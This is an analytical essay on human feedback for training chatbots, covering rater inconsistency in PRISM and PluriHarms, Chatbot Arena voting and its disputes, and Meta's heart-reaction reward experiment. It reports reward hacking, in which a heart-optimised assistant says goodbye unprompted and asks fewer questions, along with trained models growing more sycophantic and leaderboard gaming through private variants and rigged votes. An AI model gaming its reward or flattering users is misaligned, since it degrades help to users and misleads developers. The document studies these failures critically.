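PRISM's designers didn't plan any repeats, but some participants scored the same answer more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-identical items scored by the same rater and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. In their main analysis, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In an appendix analysis of 43,933 pairs, the rate was 55%. Conflicting scores are clearly common in PRISM, but their rate remains unclear from this study.

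The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the message, answer and model were identical but the scores differed by 35 points on average. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

One participant wrote "Hello", received a standard friendly greeting, and scored that same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers see no preference that could explain these scores. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 points to an answer that only repeated the question, and 1 point to the same answer another time. The researchers suspect that this person hadn't read the answer properly when they gave it 47.

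These examples illustrate the categories, but they are weak evidence of how often each occurs. The researchers studied only cases where the scores conflicted. They classified all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, partly because they used the type of content to choose the category. PRISM also shows answers together, and people may use the slider to mark differences between them. A rater who knows exactly what they like could give a plain greeting 100 next to a broken reply and 50 next to a warmer one.

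### Harm ratings that depend on the wording

The study's headline figures come from PluriHarms rather than PRISM. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so the researchers looked for pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words, and found three. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to its paraphrase.

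The ratings show both random error and shared bias. For two requests about how to reverse-engineer an app for security research, about 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the average only rose from 48.2 to 49.3 because the changes went both ways. For the reactor requests, 24% of raters made large changes, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7 because the wording pushed people in the same direction. The two reactor requests are arguably not quite equivalent, since one mentions ignoring alarms and the other maximising power. A single researcher decided which pairs counted as equivalent.

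To check the effect on new people, the researchers also surveyed 15 participants with two reworded pairs. One pair showed a significant difference, and two participants (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more. These results are enough to suggest a larger study, but not to estimate how common the effect is.

For the headline figures, they used a different measure of inconsistency. They had three language models sort the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater with at least five scores in a theme, they calculated:

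inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same size from all that rater's scores

Variance measures how spread out the scores are. A ratio near 1 means a person's scores within a theme are as scattered as their scores in general. Most raters had ratios below 1, so their judgments had some structure.

The more consistent half of the raters, those with ratios below the median, gave harm scores averaging 13.2 points higher than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points. The paper's abstract mistakenly presents the full 13.2 points as the shift in mean ratings when a developer filters out inconsistent raters.

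The researchers also simulated panels by drawing five raters at a time for each request and labeling the request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests. Their detailed count gives 17 flipped requests when only consistent raters vote, and 11 when only inconsistent raters do. The 11 flips suggest that almost any change in who votes will flip the label of some requests on which raters are closely split. A random half of the raters would have been a useful comparison.

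A more basic doubt about the measure is that it can count raters as inconsistent for telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, even when no questions are repeated. Suppose a privacy theme contains two dangerous requests and three harmless ones. One rater scores the dangerous ones 60 and 80 and the harmless ones 60, 60 and 40. Another scores the dangerous ones 90 and 85 and the harmless ones 10, 15 and 50. The variances are 160 and 1,130. If random sets of each rater's scores have a variance of 800, the first rater's ratio is 0.2 and the second's is 1.4, which counts as inconsistent.

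This could also explain part of the link with strictness. People who find nearly everything in a theme harmful give it uniformly high scores, while more lenient people give high scores only to the worst requests. A developer who removed the lenient raters would get a stricter reward model and might mistake it for a less noisy one. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by their measure improves reward models.

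### Whether unstable choices still count

Many RLHF researchers would reply that their models already account for this. Suppose someone picks answer A in 75% of contexts and B in the rest. That is a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent as a lead of 1.1 points. On this view, unstable choices reflect a weak preference, and training will recover that preference with enough labels.

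Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, where a person is weighing real considerations and the balance shifts from day to day. They object in two cases. With a non-attitude, the person has no underlying preference for the variation to reveal. And when the variation follows the wording or order of the options, a model trained on it learns something about the interface. They also doubt that adding more noise parameters would be enough, because a developer should handle each case differently, discarding non-attitudes, fixing questions that produce artefacts, and keeping genuine disagreement.

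The second case is the stronger one. Random clicks from people with no opinion tend to cancel out. The damage comes when these people all rely on the same cue. The reactor requests are an example, as is raters' preference for the second answer when a developer forgets to vary the order.

*PRISM-X* showed returning participants the descriptions of good AI behaviour that they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that these still reflected what they wanted. It's easy to agree with one's own words, and almost half edited their descriptions, though mostly in small ways. Still, people's general wishes seem steadier than their scores for particular answers.

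Kirk and colleagues had also trained two versions of one of Meta's small Llama models on the 2023 scores. One learned from everybody's pooled scores, and the other also learned a separate profile for each person from that person's own scores. Participants, who didn't know which model was which, scored the pooled version 4.3 points higher than the original model and the personal version 5.8 points higher. If the 2023 scores had been mostly noise, neither version should have gained. The extra 1.5 points for the personal version suggest that a little individual taste had survived for two years.

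One preference the crowd shared was for longer answers, despite PRISM's 50-word limit. Both trained versions wrote more than the original, and much of the pooled version's lead disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. An AI grader also found the trained versions more specific but more sycophantic, meaning they flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Participants gave higher scores to both qualities.

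## Public votes between anonymous chatbots

Unlike PRISM, whose researchers recruited and paid their raters, Chatbot Arena takes votes from anyone who visits its website. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023. It became a company called LMArena in 2025 and took the name Arena in January 2026. By June 2026 it had collected more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, according to its chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*.

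A visitor types any prompt and reads answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can keep chatting or press one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, then draws a new pair.

### What the design keeps out and lets in

Hiding the chatbots' names stops people from voting for a brand. Votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The founders also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). A regular visitor may still recognise a model by its habits of wording.

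Because visitors write their own prompts, developers have no fixed list of questions to memorise, and the voters decide what the test covers. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models. Many visitors never vote. The June 2026 totals work out at about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, although some parts of the site have no voting.

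The founders chose pairwise comparison because they saw no way to get thousands of strangers to apply the same grading scale. But a pairwise vote doesn't record why an answer won.

Voters don't have to check facts. To see how much this matters, Chiang and colleagues took pairs of answers that voters had already judged, each with one answer from GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, and one from either of two weaker models. Graduate students judged the same pairs, taking three to five minutes on each and looking things up. The voters agreed with individual students 73% to 83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79% of the time for one of the weaker models and 90% for the other. The researchers attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

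The voters also preferred the stronger model less often than the students did. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13B, a small model from Meta, in 81% of the voters' judgments and in 87% to 89% of the students'. The voters may share a bias towards answers that merely look good, but random mistakes would have a similar effect, since they pull every result towards 50%.

### From votes to ratings

Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once. It then stretches the scores to resemble chess ratings, so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

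P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

At the start of September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the text ranking with 1507 points, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was twelfth with 1489, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site. An 18-point lead gives Claude a 52.6% chance of winning a vote between the two. Conversely, if Claude had won 526 of 1,000 votes against Kimi, the rating gap would be 400 × log₁₀(526/474), or 18 points.

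First and twelfth place are therefore about five votes in a hundred apart. A thousand votes on this pair alone would leave a margin of error of three percentage points either way, too wide to show which model people prefer. Arena gets a more precise answer by using each model's battles against all its opponents. Claude Fable 5 had 27,189 votes, which gave its rating a margin of error of about 5 rating points either way.

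The Bradley–Terry model can compare two chatbots that have never been matched against each other. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, it predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time. This works only if voters ask the same kinds of questions in both sets of battles.

### Adding style to the regression

By the summer of 2024, some small models ranked surprisingly high. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, suspected that they were winning on presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control", which adds the differences in length and formatting between the two answers to the regression:

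log-odds(A beats B) = (score of A − score of B) + γ₁ × length difference + γ₂ × difference in lists + …

The remaining terms cover headers and bold text. LMSYS computes each difference relative to the total, (A − B) / (A + B), and then puts the results on a common scale. Before rescaling, answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 2% on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 33%. The regression estimates the γ values and the models' scores from the same votes. If voters tend to choose the longer answer regardless of which model wrote it, γ₁ captures that tendency, so it no longer raises a wordy model's score.

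Length had a coefficient of 0.249, eight times the next largest coefficient, which was for lists. If two models are otherwise equal, a one-unit lead in length raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. This lead is equivalent to about 43 rating points, more than twice the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. The table shows how some models' ranks changed.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
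|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The effects of length and formatting are hard to separate. When LMSYS controlled for formatting but not length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

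A larger problem is that longer answers can also be better. A model that explains its reasoning writes more and may also be right more often, in which case the regression removes some of the credit it deserves. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Style control also changes only the ratings, so a developer who trains a reward model on the raw votes will still teach it to prefer long answers unless they make a similar correction.

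### How votes reach the developers

Arena publishes some of its conversations and votes for researchers, and anyone can train on them. It also gives developers data about their own models. In May 2025, it offered them samples of up to 20% of the votes from tests of unreleased models (LMArena, 2025). Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still provides for sharing conversations from such tests so that developers can improve their models.

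These private tests affect which version gets released, even if nobody trains on the votes. A developer can enter several unfinished versions under codenames and release the one that scores highest.

Arena also makes money from this feedback through a paid evaluation service, so some of the companies it ranks are its customers. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) puts the service's revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Arena has trained a router, Max, to decide which model should handle a request, using more than five million votes, according to Sacra's investor research report *Arena Public Evaluation Infrastructure*. If voters like long answers, a router trained on their votes may send requests to wordier models.

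### The Llama 4 variant

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. The launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, gave an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That score ranked second, but the downloadable model was a different version.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the variant's battles. It said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In these battles, the variant gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). A few days later, the standard version entered the ranking in 32nd place.

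Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. It had put the word "experimental" in the variant's name, and LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out. A developer can get some of the effect of training on votes by choosing the candidate model that pleases voters most.

Style control removed only part of the variant's advantage, moving it from second place to fifth, still far above the standard version. The two versions may have differed in real quality, but the regression also left out tone. The same month, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emoji to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and the variant dropped further. Very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Emoji had almost no effect of their own once the regression accounted for tone and formatting, so the variant's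 emoji, its most conspicuous habit, probably didn't win it votes.

Each correction covers only the features that somebody has thought to measure. Tuning a model on votes will reinforce whatever features win votes, even if the developer doesn't know what they are.

### The dispute over private testing

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the leaderboard using combined records covering about two million battles and 243 models. The researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google in battles they collected between January and March 2025. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

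The first objection is statistical. Every rating is partly luck, so a developer who picks the highest of several ratings tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger one scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so the tests show how easily luck can move a model several places, but they aren't a reliable measure of the gain. The paper's description of its simulation is inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another,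 so the simulation doesn't provide a reliable figure either.

The site's operators rejected both figures. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they said the simulation's result depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Their own simulation put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Because that gain comes from luck, new votes after release reduce it. If 20,000 new votes are added to the original 3,000, an 11-point gain shrinks to about 1.4 points.

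This answer addresses luck in the long run, though a launch announcement quotes the early score. It is less convincing when the variants really differ. The operators argue in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. But "best" here means the version voters prefer. If the versions differ in length and cheerfulness as well as accuracy, testing 27 of them selects for all three, and no number of new votes will reverse that. Willison complained that LMArena's first reply had skipped over this incentive.

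The second objection is that developers receive unequal amounts of data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 30% between them. Past prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again; about 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

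To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model in the same way, except that Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared each copy with one of Meta's small Llama models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site. GPT-4o chose the winners in place of human voters.

| Share of Arena data | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
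|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model learned the test without becoming better in general. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the gain doesn't show what would happen on the real leaderboard. That caution is reasonable, especially since *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences don't track more concrete measures of a model's quality. But ArenaHard's rankings did closely match the site's own, and such a large gain from so little tuning probably carried over at least in part.

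The results on MMLU are weaker evidence of overfitting than they look. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, and a model can get better at answering people's requests without learning new facts. A test with human judges on prompts from outside the site would have been more informative.

The two sides disagree less on some of the numbers than they seem to. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding Singh and colleagues' own figure for open-weight models brings it to 38.6%.

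They also found that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. Removing models can distort the ratings because users' prompts change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, so a model removed early keeps a rating based on an older mix of languages.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. It lists retired models publicly and marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a public score before launch must confirm in writing that it will release the tested model, which would rule out a repeat of the Llama 4 mismatch through pre-launch scores. But Arena still lets developers test several variants and shares the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and limit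 each developer to a few variants at a time.

### Rigged votes

A voter can also cheat without a developer's help. Although the chatbots are anonymous, someone who recognises a model by its style can vote for it every time it appears. In February 2025, Fast Company reported a study in which hundreds of rigged votes were enough to skew the rankings, according to the references in the encyclopedia entry *Arena (AI platform)*.

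Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If a model has 27,000 votes and wins half of them, 300 extra wins raise its rating by about 4 points. In September 2026, only 3 points separated first place from third. Arena treats such small gaps as ties, but companies may not do so in their press releases.

Chiang and colleagues proposed comparing each visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flagging anyone whose pattern is too unusual. They tested this on 25 visitors who had sent repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary ones. At its stricter setting, the method caught 13 of the visitors who had sent such prompts and wrongly flagged one ordinary visitor. An attacker who mostly votes honestly would be harder to spot. LMArena's other defences in 2025 included bot detection, a daily limit on votes from each internet address, and a delay before it published results,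 which gave staff time to look for problems.

### What open voting measures

The results of these comparisons have been fairly steady over time, which matters for a ranking. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat.

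By contrast, the share of "both are bad" votes on these unchanged pairs averaged 17% over the whole period and rose by 1.7 percentage points a month within the same pair. In 14 pairs that voters saw often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The increase also appeared when the researchers followed individual voters, identified by internet address, so a change in who visits the site can't fully explain it. People had apparently got used to better chatbots or learned to look harder for flaws.

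A developer who trains on verdicts of "good" or "bad" therefore can't safely mix labels from different years. Chen and colleagues found a partial remedy, which is to estimate the drift from votes on other unchanged models and subtract it. This works because voters became harsher towards all models at about the same rate. It cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

Consistent votes can still be wrong. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer contained an invented quotation from *The Wizard of Oz*. The company has a commercial interest in showing that free votes are poor. The 52% figure is also a poor measure of how many votes were mistaken, because careful readers often disagree when two models are almost equally good.

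Votes are most useful when a reader can judge the answer by reading it, as with a joke, a plain explanation or the tone of a difficult email. They also cover far more kinds of requests than a research team could write. They're much less reliable for a confident answer about a drug dose or a legal deadline, since the voter may have asked because they didn't know the answer. People also usually vote within minutes, before they can see how the advice turned out.

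Newer projects collect other evidence alongside the votes. *DSArena* (2026) has people compare complete data analyses without knowing which model produced them. It also records the voters' reasons and objective features of the analyses and reports. In October 2026, Arena added a ranking based on whether models take unrequested actions, attribute facts to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reported that several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary list. Claude Fable, which had led the text votes a month earlier, was ninth.

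## Heart reactions as a reward in Meta's assistant

People open Meta AI, the assistant in Meta's apps, to get a recommendation or work on a personal letter, whereas they visit Arena to compare chatbots. Users occasionally press and hold one of the assistant's messages and pick a heart from the menu. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the assistant to earn more hearts and tested it on live users. This is the most fully documented test of a reaction button as a training reward.

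### What a heart records

About 0.1% of the assistant's messages get a heart, which is a low rate even for a live product. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* cites feedback rates of 0.5% to 5% for deployed language models, with some topics attracting 10 to 30 times as much feedback as others. Han and colleagues found that hearts also clustered, appearing mostly where people were bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations or doing personal writing, and that people often used a heart to end a conversation warmly.

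Meta designed this kind of menu for chats between people. In *Introducing Message Reactions and Mentions For Messenger*, Moxon (2017) presented press-and-hold reactions as a quick way to acknowledge a message or show a feeling, such as by sending a heart in reply to a photo of a cute pet. When Meta added reactions to WhatsApp, it said in *Sharing Our Vision for Communities on WhatsApp* (2022) that people could now share an opinion "without flooding chats with new messages", which means a reaction can take the place of a reply.

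The habit probably carries over to chatbots, because a user has to type another message to get more from the assistant but can tap a heart and leave when finished. If so, users will tend to heart the last message of a conversation, whatever its quality.

A missing heart is even harder to interpret. The user may have disliked the answer, liked it and moved on, or never discovered that holding a finger on a message opens a menu.

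### Why hearts and not thumbs

Han and colleagues wanted a user signal (a reaction or action logged in a live product) that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. They admit the choice often starts from "vibes". To check their choice, they looked at what new users did on their first day and whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later. They adjusted for how many prompts each person had sent and how often that person had generated images.

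They report the results as odds ratios, where the odds of returning are:

odds = P(user returns) / (1 − P(user returns))

A rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. If 30% of users normally return, these figures correspond to return rates of 31.6%, 31.0% and 28.5%. Ten percentage points, the difference between giving no hearts in ten messages and giving one, is very large when the average rate is 0.1%.

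Hearts therefore predict whether users return slightly better than thumbs-up do, but the correlation can't prove that earning more hearts brings people back. Someone who already likes the assistant is more likely both to give hearts and to return, and adjusting for the number of prompts doesn't remove this difference between users. The regression also compares different people using the assistant, so it doesn't show how people would respond if training changed the assistant.

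Han and colleagues ran a randomised experiment that could settle the question, but they report only its results for heart reactions and list retention among the goals for future work.

### A classifier that predicts hearts

A random sample of a million messages would contain about 1,000 hearts, so a classifier could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. Han and colleagues therefore oversampled messages with hearts, building a dataset of a million examples that included 100,000 of them. If none of those are duplicates, finding them took about 100 million messages.

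Each example contains up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the assistant's reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. The researchers trained a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters to predict the label, using the loss:

loss = −log P(heart) if the reply got a heart, or −log(1 − P(heart)) if it didn't

Oversampling replies that received hearts inflates the classifier's predictions. The odds of a heart are 1 to 999 in live traffic and 1 to 9 in the training data, 111 times higher. A classifier that fits this data perfectly will give a score of 10% to a reply with a real chance of 0.1%, and 18% to a reply with a real chance of 0.2%. The order stays the same, so the scores can still rank replies, but they aren't the real chances of getting a heart.

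Labelling every reply that gets no heart as 0 is a bigger compromise. If people were equally likely to leave no heart after every type of good reply, this would only weaken the signal. But people respond to a good clarifying question by typing an answer, while they may give a kind word a heart, so the classifier learns that the kind word is better.

Hearts also don't compare replies, as RLHF data usually does, because each user sees only one. To test whether single labels are enough, the researchers took a public set of pairwise comparisons from Anthropic, randomly discarded one answer from each pair, and labelled the remaining answer 1 if raters had chosen it and 0 if they had rejected it. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on full comparisons, and the gap shrank with more data.

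That test was easier than the real task. Because the researchers discarded answers at random, the user's message did not help predict the label. In live traffic it is a strong predictor, since someone who has just written "thank you, you're so sweet" may put a heart on almost any reply. A classifier can therefore do well by recognising such messages, without learning much about the replies.

This makes one of the headline results less impressive. On 5,000 later conversations, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning it gave a reply with a heart a higher score than one without 85% of the time. But those replies came from different conversations. During training, the classifier has to choose between replies to the same message, and the AUROC doesn't measure how well it does that.

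In a second, more convincing check, Han and colleagues had the classifier score ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had seen when it tried those versions on users. The correlation was 0.95. Differences in how friendly the conversations were can't explain this, because every version answered the same prompts. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99, but even 0.8 would be high enough for a developer to use the classifier before a launch to hold back a version likely to get fewer hearts. Han and colleagues recommend this only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

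Those ten versions had not been trained to earn hearts, though. A measure that works for such versions may fail once a model is trained directly to increase it.

### Three rewards with separate prompts

Han and colleagues used the heart classifier alongside two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, that they trained on expert annotators' pairwise choices. The heart classifier scored replies to messages from real users, the helpfulness model scored answers to instructions and reasoning problems, and the safety model scored replies to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

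The policy, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, generated four replies to each prompt. The matching reward model picked the best one, and training made replies like it more likely, with the usual KL penalty. A run took about 10,000 steps of 128 examples each and used 256 high-end GPUs for one to two days.

The researchers trained three versions, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 (9% of the total weight) in the "moderate" version and 0.3 (23%) in the "aggressive" one.

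Using separate prompts for each reward makes the mixture simple to run, but it meant that no helpfulness score penalized a charming but useless reply to a user's message from the heart set. The other rewards could discourage such replies only indirectly, through what the policy learned on other prompts.

The researchers then ran an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions of a product and compares what they do. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The table combines the live results with tests on fixed sets of prompts.

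| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Live hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to hostile prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
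| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The moderate version got 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the aggressive version got 28% more. The classifier's average score had risen by 18% and 33% respectively, so it overestimated both gains but ranked them correctly.

The aggressive version received roughly one extra heart per 3,600 prompts, and the moderate version roughly one per 10,300. The increases were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. The researchers had checked beforehand that the classifier had little preference for long replies, a bias that Arena had to correct afterwards.

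Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages mean little because Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful only relative to one another. The differences in points, 0.07 and 0.25, are more informative. Taken at face value, they mean that annotators would prefer a typical moderate reply to a baseline reply about 48% of the time, and a typical aggressive reply about 44% of the time. The first loss is tiny, but the second is noticeable and also affects users who never touch the heart button.

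### How certain the gains are

Han and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 187 extra hearts per million for the moderate version, and 187 to 374 for the aggressive one. Their formula treats every prompt as an independent trial, but they randomized users rather than prompts, and one user can send many prompts and give many hearts.

If 1,000 hearts come from 1,000 different people, the total typically varies by chance by about 32 in either direction. If they come from 250 people who give four each, it varies by about 63.

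Dubarry (2015), in *Confidence intervals for AB-test*, measured the effect of this mistake on click data from a million search users. He simulated 500 tests in which both groups got the same treatment, so about 95% of the 95% intervals should have included zero. When he treated each display as independent, only 59% did, and the real spread was about twice what the formula gave. When he treated each user as independent, the intervals worked. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives the same general warning.

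Heart reactions may cluster more or less than those clicks. If the spread were also twice as large here, the moderate version's result would be compatible with anything from about 80 fewer hearts per million to about 280 more. Widening the original error margin by only 8% would be enough for the interval to include zero. The aggressive version's gain would still be above zero if the spread doubled, with an interval of roughly 90 to 470 extra hearts per million.

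The only version with a reliable gain in hearts had also visibly learned to game them, which weakens the conclusion that the moderate version strikes a healthy balance.

### From a button to "bye"

The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and it did so again when the user typed more. In another example, a user greeted a Love-optimised version partway through a conversation, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising a measured reward in ways that don't serve its purpose.

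People tend to give a heart when they are leaving, and by then the assistant is often saying goodbye too. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The farewell and the heart both came from the end of a pleasant conversation, but the classifier learned to give farewells high scores. Training then favoured farewells even when the user wasn't leaving.

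For the same reason, both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. An encouraging ending invites a heart more than a question like "What's on your mind?", which invites the user to type. In one comparison, a user said their day was going badly. The baseline ended by asking what was wrong, while the higher-scoring reply ended by reassuring the user that tough times pass and offering resources.

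Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one didn't repeat its farewells. But the moderate version's rate of "bye" had nearly tripled, and its questions had halved. More than half of the total increase in farewells had already happened at a heart weight of 0.1. The weight controls how strong the habit is, and the moderate version seems to have a milder form of it.

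But farewells probably explain little of the gain in hearts. The aggressive version produced about 20,800 more messages with "bye" per million than the baseline. If each had a 0.2% chance of a heart instead of 0.1%, that would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. This estimate leaves out farewells that don't contain the word, but most of the gain seems to have come from the warmer tone. The researchers noticed the farewells because the word is easy to count. They used a sentiment classifier and read examples by hand to find other changes, and acknowledge that this could miss subtler ones.

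The hack is consistent with the classifier doing its job, which was to predict hearts, since hearts did increase. As with any shared bias, more data of the same kind wouldn't fix the problem, and it could make it worse if the data came from a version that says goodbye too often. If messages with "bye" remained twice as likely as other messages to get a heart, they would receive 5.6% of the aggressive version's hearts, compared with 1.4% of the baseline's.

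Han and colleagues suggest first discarding replies with a low helpfulness score, then choosing the one with the highest heart score from the rest. This should remove a goodbye sent to a user who has just said hello but keep one sent to a user who is leaving. They didn't test this, and it would work only if the helpfulness model judges goodbyes well. In practice, they tried several heart weights and stopped before the hacking became obvious.

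### Refusals that nobody loves

The heart classifier also penalised some proper refusals. A user who asks for something dangerous and is politely refused is unlikely to press a heart, so the refusal gets the same label as a useless reply.

Experiments on refusals suggest that this bias is widespread. *Let Them Down Easy! Contextual Effects of LLM Guardrails on User Perceptions* (2025) found that people reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. How the chatbot responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people judged its behaviour to be. The user's intent accounted for less than 0.1%, so whether a refusal was justified made hardly any difference. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers. Explanations helped, but people who received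 refusals were still slightly less satisfied on average than those whose chatbot never refused.

Han and colleagues tried to remove the examples that taught the classifier to score safe behaviour lower, using a small safety classifier to find them. The bias barely changed, so they did no major filtering, kept the data from hostile users, and relied on the separate safety reward to counter the bias.

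The paper doesn't explain why the filter did so little. One possible reason is that a filter can remove harmful answers that got hearts and proper refusals that didn't, but it can't add the missing hearts to good refusals. The remaining data still includes mistaken refusals of harmless requests, which annoy users and are worded much like proper refusals. A classifier trained on this data would still learn that "I can't help with that" rarely gets a heart.

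Relabelling might work better than deletion. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real conversations, uses a language model to check whether the assistant refused and whether the request was harmful. This separates justified refusals from mistaken ones, so a developer could stop counting the justified ones as failures. Whether a refusal counts as a failure would then depend on the developer's safety rules instead of users' feedback.

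The safety reward seems to have contained most of the damage. Unsafe replies to hostile prompts rose by 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version and 1.3 in the aggressive one, so tripling the heart weight didn't make the problem worse. Han and colleagues give no margin of error for these rates, so the rise may partly be chance, but a bias against refusals would also produce a rise.

### Who speaks for users

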